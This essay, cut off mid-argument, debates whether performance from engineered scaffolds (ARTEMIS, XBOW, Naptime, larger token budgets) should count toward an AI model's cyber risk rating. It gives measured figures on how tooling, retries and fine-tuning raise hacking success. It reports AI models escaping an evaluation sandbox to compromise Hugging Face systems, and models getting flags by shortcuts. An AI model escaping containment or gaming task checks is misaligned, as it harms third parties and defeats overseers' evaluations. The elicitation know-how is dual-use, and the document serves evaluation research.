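# Whether the performance of engineered systems should count toward a model's cyber risk rating

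## What a cyber risk rating is and what the dispute is about

A cyber risk rating is a judgement of how capable an AI model is at offensive cyber work: finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving through a network after breaking in. The model's developer usually makes this judgement, but sometimes an outside evaluator does. The rating determines which safeguards the model gets, such as training it to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of all six companies, which are members of the Forum, an industry body.

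A language model on its own only produces text. Before it can attack anything, someone has to connect it to software that runs its commands and returns the results. That software may be a page of code or the product of months of work by security specialists, and the same model can score modestly with the first and far better with the second. The dispute is over which performance the rating should reflect.

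### From threat model to safeguards

Rating a model's cyber risk starts with a threat model, which states who might attack, with what resources, by what steps and with what harm. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to write out the steps of an attack in order, state the skills and tools they assume the attacker has, and look for the steps where help from an AI would remove the biggest obstacles. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

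The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, which is a written description of an ability that moves a model to a higher rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" without human guidance. For example, a model would meet the threshold if it could find a flaw in a well-defended web browser, write the exploit and take over the machine by itself, and do the same to many other equally well-defended targets. It would not meet the threshold if it needed an expert to point it to the faulty code.

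OpenAI then runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would indicate a model may be near a threshold. It can also have human experts probe the model in slower "deep dives". An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence, since no score is decisive by itself, and makes a recommendation that the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows how much this leaves to judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level, and it tightened its internal controls on that basis. By 1 September it had rated Astra Critical, the first model to which it had given that rating. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but worried that the answers had been in the model's training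 data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component, and during that test Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

Results from an outside evaluator, the security firm Irregular, look less decisive. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, with no Elite challenge solved. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so Irregular's grades evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for the model. These figures don't translate directly into "many well-protected systems", so someone had to judge whether that description applied.

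The last step is to apply safeguards, which OpenAI must have in place before it releases a model rated High. If the rating is Critical, it must also protect the model during development. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Some of this now overlaps with legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, is the company's filing under California's and the European Union's rules for frontier models.

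### What a wrong rating costs

A developer that rates a model too low releases it with protections meant for a weaker one. How much this matters depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the developer can then withdraw the model. That reasoning fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them. Users can also easily remove the filters from these models, according to *AI Capability Levels*, a Golden Gate Institute background paper on AI and hacking.

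Harm can also come before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the episode. None of those models can have been rated Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that rating and OpenAI states that Astra was not involved. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it was already using on released products would have prevented the attack, which implies that the evaluation ran without them. It is uncertain whether a higher rating would have changed that, but Critical is the level at which OpenAI's own rules require protection during development.

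Rating a model too high does less harm, but the harm is much more certain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and a significant number of Astra workloads stood idle until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own vulnerabilities. Blocking that work matters because these models do find flaws. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a later security model available only to vetted customers, to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker classed as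 high severity.

### Scaffolds and the effort behind them

The software around a model, called its scaffold or harness, gives the model instructions, tools, memory and repeated attempts. The simplest kind is a loop with a command line. The program sends the model a task. The model replies with a command, the program runs it and sends back the output, and this repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out.

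A model can find real vulnerabilities with little added engineering. *Claude Code used to find remotely exploitable Linux kernel vulnerability*, from daily.dev, reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the company's coding agent Claude Code over the Linux kernel's source files with a simple script and no custom tooling. Maintainers confirmed and patched five flaws, one of them 23 years old. But Claude Code is itself a scaffold that Anthropic's engineers built, so the result depended on more engineering than Carlini's script.

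Further along the range, specialists guide much of the work. Netskope's *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs*, a security vendor's account of its own research, describes a model that did best when staff gave it a narrow, inspectable part of the system.

An engineered system, which combines a model with a scaffold and specialist tools that took experts substantial time to build, is at the far end. OpenAI's work on Linux with GPT-6 Cyber belongs towards this end. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes the five-stage pipeline that researchers built: discovery, testing against running software, assessing whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, writing a patch, and human review. The pipeline produced 2,308 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,724 and yielded working exploits for 948. The experiment used about $1.2 million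 in computing credits, or roughly $1,300 for each exploitable flaw, excluding the researchers' salaries.

The engineering effort is the expert time, computing and money spent on the system around a model rather than on training the model. There is no agreed line between a scaffold and an engineered system, and what counts as "substantial time" depends on who is judging. A state agency might consider six months of work by a ten-person team a small project.

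### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Careless testing makes a model look weak, so evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard method of elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare.

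The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what someone who had more skill or put in more effort could get from the same model. The size of the gap depends on who is using the model. Suppose a model solves 4 of 20 tasks in the developer's test and 12 in a system built by specialists. The gap is 8 tasks for those specialists, but it may be zero for someone with little skill or motivation.

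On the day of the rating, the evaluator can't see how much better a stronger system would do, because an evaluator who had built that system would have reported its result. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound and allows for the uncertainty when it judges. This is sensible, but the panel still has to guess a great deal if it has no estimate of how far the true value is above the lower bound.

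### The two positions

The first position holds that the extra performance should be credited to the engineers, because a rating is supposed to describe the model. When specialists spend months building a system around a model, they add their own knowledge of where to look, which tools to use, and how to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. On this view, people who can do that were already dangerous. Counting their result towards the model's rating would attribute their skill to the model and restrict everyone's access because of what a few experts managed.

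The second position is based on the purpose of the rating, which is to help choose safeguards that stop attackers. The attackers who could do the most damage are well-resourced state actors, meaning government hacking organisations with expert staff, money and time, and they will build the best system they can. A rating based on a weaker system mostly measures what the evaluator was willing to spend, and safeguards chosen using that rating will fail against the attackers they were meant to stop.

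The first position is a reconstruction. Its best premise comes from Carter Musheno, who argues in the CSIS piece that evaluators should measure the risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has. Netskope's remark about narrow slices also supports it, since someone had to choose the slice. Neither source concludes that engineered performance should stay out of a rating, and Musheno in fact wants tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model.

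The second position comes closer to having a named defender. OpenAI writes that its tests should approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract. That commits the company to strong engineering if the adversary is strong, but leaves open who the adversary is. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum found that developers' frameworks generally set no thresholds based on highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although Microsoft's top level does mention them. The Forum adds that such attackers may gain less from AI tools at first, which supports the other side. But the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that have already used AI agents in their operations. None of these sources makes the full argument that the threat from state attackers creates a duty to test with state-level engineering.

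### Three questions that get run together

People switch within a single sentence between asking what the model can do, who deserves the credit for a result, and what safeguards the model needs. A good part of the disagreement comes from this switching.

The question of ability has no answer until someone names the setup. In the invented case above, "it solves 4 of 20" and "it solves 12 of 20" are both true. Credit is harder. Suppose the specialists also try an older model, with these results:

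| Tasks solved out of 20 (invented) | Plain loop | Engineered system |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 3 |
| Newer model | 4 | 12 |

The newer model solves 3 more tasks than the older one in the plain loop and 9 more in the engineered system. The engineering adds 2 tasks for the older model and 8 for the newer one. Because the newer model and the engineering each increase the other's contribution, there is no single correct way to divide credit for the 12 tasks between them.

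A model-swap comparison runs the same engineered system with different models, and OpenAI has published a real one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports the company's figures, in which GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux flaws and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 in the same research harness. Because the harness stayed the same, it can't explain the difference by itself. But the figures fill only the right-hand column of the table, and GPT-6 Cyber is tuned for security while GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, so some of the difference may come from the specialised training.

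Safeguards depend on who can reach the model, what those people can build, and what they could do without it, so they can vary while the rating stays the same. Astra is rated Critical regardless of who uses it, but approved defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme are due to get more of its cyber ability than the default version offers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a further tier, Daybreak Red, for models trained specifically for security work.

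Whether the engineers or the model deserve credit for a system's performance matters to decisions about safeguards only if people who can build such a system gain little from having the model. If they do gain little, the first position is strong. Otherwise, the model may still have supplied something the attacker lacked, even if the engineers did most of the work.

A Golden Gate Institute paper, written in late 2024 and updated in May 2025, describes a practical system as a model inside a scaffold. It explicitly assumes that most of the effort of building such a system goes into the model, so it labels each system by the level of model required. Exceptions get the suffix "-tuned". For example, if GPT-4 could write a really good targeted phishing email only after substantial extra training, the label would be "GPT-4-tuned". The same suffix covers tasks that need a lot of work on the scaffold.

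Stating the assumption in writing lets readers dispute it. One weakness is that the suffix shows that someone made an extra effort but not how much, so a modest round of training on a thousand examples and a platform that took months can get the same label. The other is that effort doesn't measure performance. Training a frontier model costs so much that "most of the effort goes into the model" could be true of nearly every system, including one in which a comparatively cheap scaffold triples the number of successful attacks. An attacker who already has access to the model pays only for the scaffold.

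## How much engineering changes measured hacking performance

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model's hacking ability in modest terms. XBOW sells an automated platform for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. On 15 August, the company announced that its platform had broken into nearly twice as many live targets with GPT-5 as with the models it had used before. Comparing OpenAI's account with XBOW's result doesn't measure how much engineering adds to a model, although later experiments come closer.

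### GPT-5 in the laboratory, on a platform and in contests

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are security puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden string called the flag, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), written by two members of XBOW's staff, quotes the main findings from OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model. GPT-5 did about as well on the CTFs as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, or slightly worse. It solved none of the range scenarios unaided, including the easy ones, and OpenAI placed it below the High threshold. OpenAI also warned in the card that these results were probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them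 substantially.

OpenAI also hired an outside tester, Irregular. *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, Irregular's report, says that GPT-5 could plan and carry out sophisticated attacks, but not reliably. In some runs it identified the right approach and then didn't pursue it. A better scaffold might correct such failures, for example by keeping a list of leads and sending the model back to the ones it dropped.

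XBOW's platform surrounds the model with specialised tools, teams of agents that each look for one class of flaw, a coordinator that hands out leads, and validators that check each exploit before the platform reports it. The company's previous best setup, which mixed Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, passed 55% of an internal benchmark, and GPT-5 passed 79%. GPT-5 took a median of 17 iterations to produce an exploit, compared with 24 for the earlier setup. On live systems, a single run with GPT-5 found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the earlier setup had found, while a single run of the earlier setup found 23% of those that GPT-5 had found.

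These differences are large, but they come from changing the model. GPT-5 scored 79% inside XBOW's system, 24 points more than the 55% scored by the mix of Sonnet and Gemini. Measuring the system's own contribution would require running GPT-5 in a plain loop on the same tasks, and XBOW reports no such run. OpenAI's scores can't be used instead, because OpenAI used different tasks. XBOW also sells the platform, and outsiders can't inspect its benchmark.

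The results are indirect evidence about the platform. GPT-5 and o3 performed nearly the same in OpenAI's tests, whereas de Moor and Ziegler write that they had little success with o3 and a great deal with GPT-5. This evidence is weak because they give no score for o3. They tentatively attribute the difference to GPT-5's ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that explore a target and, depending on what turns up, begin the next stage of the attack. If they are right, OpenAI's tests gave the model too little opportunity to benefit from a skill that mattered a lot on real targets.

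But GPT-5 has done well in hacking contests with little custom engineering. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in three live contests, either pasting each challenge into ChatGPT with a prompt a few sentences long or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in one contest, 49th of 474 in another and 43rd of 518 in the third, ahead of roughly 90% to 93% of the field. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so GPT-5 can't have memorised the answers. Only 32 of 368 teams solved one of the cryptography problems. GPT-5 solved it in 35 minutes, while the median time for the successful human teams was almost six hours.

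"Little engineering" needs some qualification. When ChatGPT produced a faulty solution, the researchers showed it the error message, which is a small amount of human help but also the kind of feedback a scaffold is meant to provide. Codex, like Claude Code, is also a scaffold. The three solutions that the report analyses in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses more computing for each answer, while the system card compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking.

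The contest results don't contradict OpenAI's assessment either. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 and with its own threshold, not with human teams, and "comparable to o3" leaves open how good o3 was. Contest puzzles also have a known solution and a clear end, unlike an intrusion into a network. Reworr and colleagues write that AI couldn't yet carry out full cyber operations without scaffolding and human guidance. But their experiment suggests that a model with a modest laboratory assessment may not need months of engineering to do well on bounded problems. The contest result took little more than a subscription and someone willing to paste in error messages.

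GPT-5's failure on the ranges is now dated. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a later model completed a simulated 32-step corporate intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI later treated the GPT-5.6 models as High too. GPT-5 is still a useful case because several groups tested it in very different setups.

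### One model in several scaffolds

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison missing from XBOW's post. It tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Five of the setups used GPT-5. Two of these produced no findings, because Incalmo's rigid plan stalled at early reconnaissance and the model refused the task in MAPTA. The other three were Codex, a simple research scaffold called CyAgent, and ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent creates sub-agents, writes specialised instructions for each, and passes their findings to a separate module that tries to reproduce them.

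The researchers scored each vulnerability by adding its technical difficulty to a severity weight, which ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. The humans scored between 25.4 and 111.4.

| GPT-5 inside | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score | Humans outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Codex | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |

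All three setups used the same model, and ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as high as CyAgent. The gap in valid findings was smaller, with about six for ARTEMIS and four for each of the other two, so much of the difference in score comes from how difficult and serious the flaws were. Each figure describes one setup on one network, and the ratio could easily change on a different network.

Part of ARTEMIS's advantage was that it kept working for longer. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the researchers counted ARTEMIS's first ten hours. Engineering also kept the model productive for that long, because ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and resumes from the summary.

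On Cybench, a public set of CTF puzzles, the advantage almost disappeared. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, which would correspond to 18 and 17 of 37 tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They hadn't expected much improvement, because ARTEMIS helps the model plan and organise work across a large network but gives it no new security knowledge. A developer who tested both scaffolds only on Cybench would have concluded that the engineering hardly mattered.

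The choice of models also mattered. A second version of ARTEMIS, which used a mix of supervising models and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents, scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten humans. In CyAgent, however, Sonnet 4 scored only 23.6, close to GPT-5's 19.4. The comparison isn't controlled, because the ARTEMIS mix included other models, but it fits the pattern in which the scaffold and the model each increase how much the other adds to the score.

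Refusals account for some of the differences between scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code and GPT-5 refused it in MAPTA, but neither model refused in ARTEMIS. An evaluator could mistake such a refusal for inability. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI does.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of scaffolds by a vendor, the Spanish company Alias Robotics. The company ran its own mid-range model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The best two scaffolds, which were wrappers around the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each solved 15. The worst was the group's own security framework, which solved 7, though its limit of $10 and 100 turns per run probably held it back. Even so, specialised engineering doesn't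 guarantee a better score than a good general tool that anyone can download.

The group then tested coordination. Four scaffolds working in parallel without communicating solved 17 challenges, the same number as the pooled results of four separate runs. When the scaffolds could post findings to a shared workspace, they solved 19 for $5,480. Codex alone had solved 15 for $1,713, so the four additional challenges cost about $940 each. The scaffolds solved only two more of the 33 challenges when they could communicate, and that difference could be luck. The group deliberately chose a mid-range model because a stronger one would have solved the easier challenges in any scaffold and narrowed the differences.

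Because no scaffold is best at everything, an evaluator who uses only one will probably miss some of what a model can do. Some evaluators account for this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best on one of its test suites. This is closer to what a determined user could get, though choosing the best scaffold after seeing the results inflates the rate somewhat through luck.

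### Tools and checks

Experiments that compare whole scaffolds don't show which part caused the difference in performance. Glazunov and Brand (2024) came closer to separating the effects of the parts when they tested Project Naptime, an early system from Google's security research team Project Zero, on Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Meta had given each model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit the program, in a fixed format with no room for reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt cyber exploitation.

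Naptime let the models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It checked each proposed solution automatically and could make several independent attempts. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times, which makes it possible to see how much came from repetition and how much from the rest. These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model has to exploit a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory:

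| | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, 20 attempts with the old prompt helped far less than one attempt with Naptime. Naptime barely helped the two weaker models on a single attempt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to use so many tools correctly in sequence. They also noticed that their prompt didn't include an instruction to look for a vulnerability. Adding that instruction in one sentence raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, a bigger improvement than it got from all the tools.

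Google advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, based on GPT-4 Turbo's score rising from a published 0.05 to 1.00. Most of that reflects how restrictive the original test was. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the benchmark's harder memory corruption tests and added better crash detection. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.32 in 20 attempts with the old prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, an improvement of about 70%. This is probably a better guide to how much the tools helped. Glazunov and Brand still thought that such systems needed substantial progress before they would affect security researchers' daily work.

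The basic parts of Naptime later became standard. By 2026, evaluators normally gave models a command line and Python from the start, so the engineering that produced a large improvement in 2024 is now part of the baseline. Any figure for "the gain from scaffolding" therefore depends on what the evaluator counted as no scaffolding.

One recent experiment measured the effects of tools and written expertise separately, though on defensive work. *CTIFoundry* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4 on cyber threat intelligence, such as matching an attack report to standard catalogues of techniques. The model scored 0.610 without either aid, 0.672 with written procedures alone, 0.746 with specialised search tools alone, and 0.829 with both. The tools helped most when the model could look up the answer. The procedures accounted for most of the improvement in classifying descriptions written in ordinary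 prose. The split could easily be different for hacking, but the same design would work there and needs only four runs of the benchmark.

A system's high score can come almost entirely from the engineering around the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a system built on a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) that found all nine vulnerabilities the researchers had planted in an application. When they turned off the hand-written hints, the pattern-matching layer and a step that tidied up the outputs, the same model produced no confirmed vulnerabilities on the same target. One target with nine flaws is too little evidence to estimate the typical size of the effect.

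This small model gained enormously from its scaffold, while the weaker models in Naptime gained little, probably because the scaffolds worked differently. Naptime gave the model more options and let it choose among them, which favours a capable model. The other scaffold left the model fewer decisions to make. *Cochise* (2026) cites earlier work in which this second kind of structure helped smaller models attack networks of several machines, and adds that the benefit may be temporary if later models can do the planning themselves.

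### Attempts, budgets and further training

Repeating attempts is the simplest way to improve performance by spending more money. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the task.

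Repeated attempts only help an attacker who can recognise the successful one and can keep going after the failures. Success is often easy to recognise in hacking, since the attacker can see whether the program crashes. How many failures they can tolerate depends on the target. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can retry as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses.

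*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small computing budget and no outside expertise. The Princeton-led team used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. Their main test was 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, which draws on a contest for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved a task on a single attempt 58% of the time.

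They tried five changes:

- more independent attempts at each task;
- more rounds of interaction within an attempt;
- letting the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure;
- further training on the model's own successful attempts;
- letting the model redesign the scaffold's workflow.

Of these methods, rewriting the prompt after failures worked best, because the model could learn from what had gone wrong instead of starting afresh. With eight hours on one H100 (a high-end AI processor) or the equivalent, costing less than $36, it improved performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% of tasks to at least about 81%, or roughly from 21 tasks to 29.

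The comparison favors the attacker because the baseline counts single attempts, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is fair for targets that allow unlimited retries. If the attacker gets only one chance, only improvements made in advance help, and those used more computing for less benefit. The tasks were also fairly easy. The $36 covers the processors but not the researchers' work designing the five methods and writing the code, although a later attacker could reuse the code.

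The further training needed very little data. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful attempts for five passes, and it did better on tasks it hadn't seen. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, so additional attempts helped less. An attacker must be able to alter a model's weights to train it this way, so an outsider can't do it to a closed model unless the developer offers a training service.

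A larger token budget can improve performance even within one attempt. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use before the test ends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised its cap to 50 million tokens, and its collaborator Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its own tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60.

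AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. A well-funded attacker might pay for that on one valuable target, but an evaluator has to pay for it across a whole set of tasks. Even at the present cap, a hundred tasks with ten repeats each would cost about $10,000 at $10 a run.

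None of this required a new security tool, but the scaffold played some part. AISI had to add software that condenses the history of a long run so that it fits in the model's working memory. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. However, newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones did in the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use that budget must come at least partly from the model.

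*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the institute, covered a wider range of models. It reported results for ten models, including GPT-5, on 71 CTF tasks, and for five models on the 32-step corporate intrusion. The researchers deliberately kept the methods simple, giving the models large budgets, condensed histories and permission to resubmit after a wrong answer. Larger budgets substantially improved the cyber results, and across the study newer models usually gained more from them. McFadyen and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on what simple, general methods can bring out. However, the software told the models whether they had completed each cyber task, which could make them look more capable than they would be in a real attack, where the signal isn't always so clear.

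Irregular's own results over time are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's hard private challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolding and tools. But each point on its graph averages the results of the best models of the time in the scaffold Irregular was using then, so the figures don't show how much the scaffolding contributed.

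Nearly all of these experiments measure success by counting captured flags, but a model can capture a flag without hacking anything. It can remember the answer, look it up, guess it, or find the flag in an exposed file. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing how a model obtained each flag and applies it to 1,435 attempts by six models. More attempts and longer runs probably give a model more opportunities for these shortcuts as well as for real exploits, so some of the gain from a larger budget may not be a gain in hacking ability.

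### What takes experts and what takes money

The changes that evaluators have tested differ a good deal in what an attacker would need in order to make them.

| Change | What it takes | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets | Money | Each further improvement costs more than the last |
| Repeated attempts | Money and a target that permits retries | Tasks the model never solves |
| Checking of results | Little where success is obvious; security experts where it isn't | Flaws that the checker misjudges |
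| Tools | Security and software experts to design them, much less skill to reuse them | Models too weak to operate them |
| Coordination | Software engineers, plus knowledge of how attacks unfold | Short, self-contained puzzles |
| Further training | An alterable model, some machine-learning skill and modest computing | Too much training on too few examples |

Spending on computing can replace some of the specialists' work. Wei and colleagues had the model improve its own prompt and workflow. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues generated one of their five scaffolds by having a model rewrite it repeatedly and keeping the versions that scored better. That scaffold solved 10 of the 33 challenges, fewer than the best general coding agents but more than the hand-built security framework. In both studies, people still had to set up the process and supply tasks with clear answers.

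Expertise seems hardest to replace in checking whether findings are real. XBOW's experts built validators for each type of flaw, but GPT-5 still produced some cross-site scripting exploits (attacks that plant code in a web page) that the validator wrongly accepted. ARTEMIS had a module dedicated to checking, yet 45% of what GPT-5 submitted through it was invalid. A professional team can sort through false alarms by hand. An attacker without that skill would struggle to know which findings to act on, and running the system more times would not solve this problem.

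The best-measured gains come from using more tokens, because anyone with a few thousand dollars can repeat a test with a larger budget. AISI and others have done so and published the curves. Months of specialist work cost far more to study, and the companies that do such work have little commercial reason to publish how their platform compares with a plain loop. De Moor and Ziegler don't say how many hours went into XBOW's platform. Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of specialist work. Their system, ARTEMIS, had an advantage over CyAgent that ranged from a factor of 2.7 on a live network to almost nothing on Cybench. A developer therefore has little data for estimating how much specialists could add to its model's performance.

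## The argument that the engineers deserve the credit

GPT-5 did far better in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent on the same network, so it's natural to credit the difference to the people who built ARTEMIS. Someone who wants to keep that difference out of GPT-5's rating could argue like this:

1. A cyber risk rating describes a model.
2. An ability that appears only after experts have spent months building a system around the model is partly the experts' ability.
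3. Counting that ability would therefore rate the experts.
4. So the rating should leave it out.

The claims about the model and the experts are each about half right. Even if both were completely right, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because developers use ratings to choose safeguards, and that choice doesn't depend on who deserves credit.

### What "the model" includes

A language model on its own can't write a sentence. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain that the bare model takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software has to cut the text into tokens, turn the scores into probabilities and pick the next token. Commercial products add standing instructions, content filters and connections to other programs, often without the user seeing them.

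Every rating of "the model" therefore describes the model plus some software, so anyone who wants to exclude engineering has to say which software counts as engineering. Harding and Sharadin suggest that features that stay fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model, while those that evaluators vary are background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting a vase. They regard this division as largely a convention, which evaluators should judge by its usefulness.

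Under this rule, a specialist platform that evaluators use in some tests but not others is a background condition. But Harding and Sharadin think it's appropriate to treat the result as a new model when scaffolding becomes especially complex, for instance by chaining many calls to the model. ARTEMIS, with its supervisor and sub-agents, might well qualify. That would help the engineers' side, because the high score would belong to "GPT-5 in ARTEMIS" and GPT-5 would keep its lower one.

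This is decent philosophical support for excluding engineered performance, but it doesn't help a developer much, because Harding and Sharadin give no measure of complexity and the features they treat as fixed change over time. The tools that made Project Naptime unusual in 2024, for example, are now standard. More importantly, anyone with access to GPT-5 can put it inside ARTEMIS without training anything or asking OpenAI's permission. If the combination is a new model, GPT-5's users can make new models, and a rating used to decide who may use GPT-5 has to take that into account.

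### What it takes to have a capability

Whether an ability belongs to the model or the experts depends on what it means to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin think most evaluators assume that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. This works well for failed tests, since a failure in bad conditions doesn't prove inability. But it counts too many successes as evidence of ability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition.

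They deal with such cases by adapting an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. Their version for models, the conditional analysis, is roughly that a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across a range of test questions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

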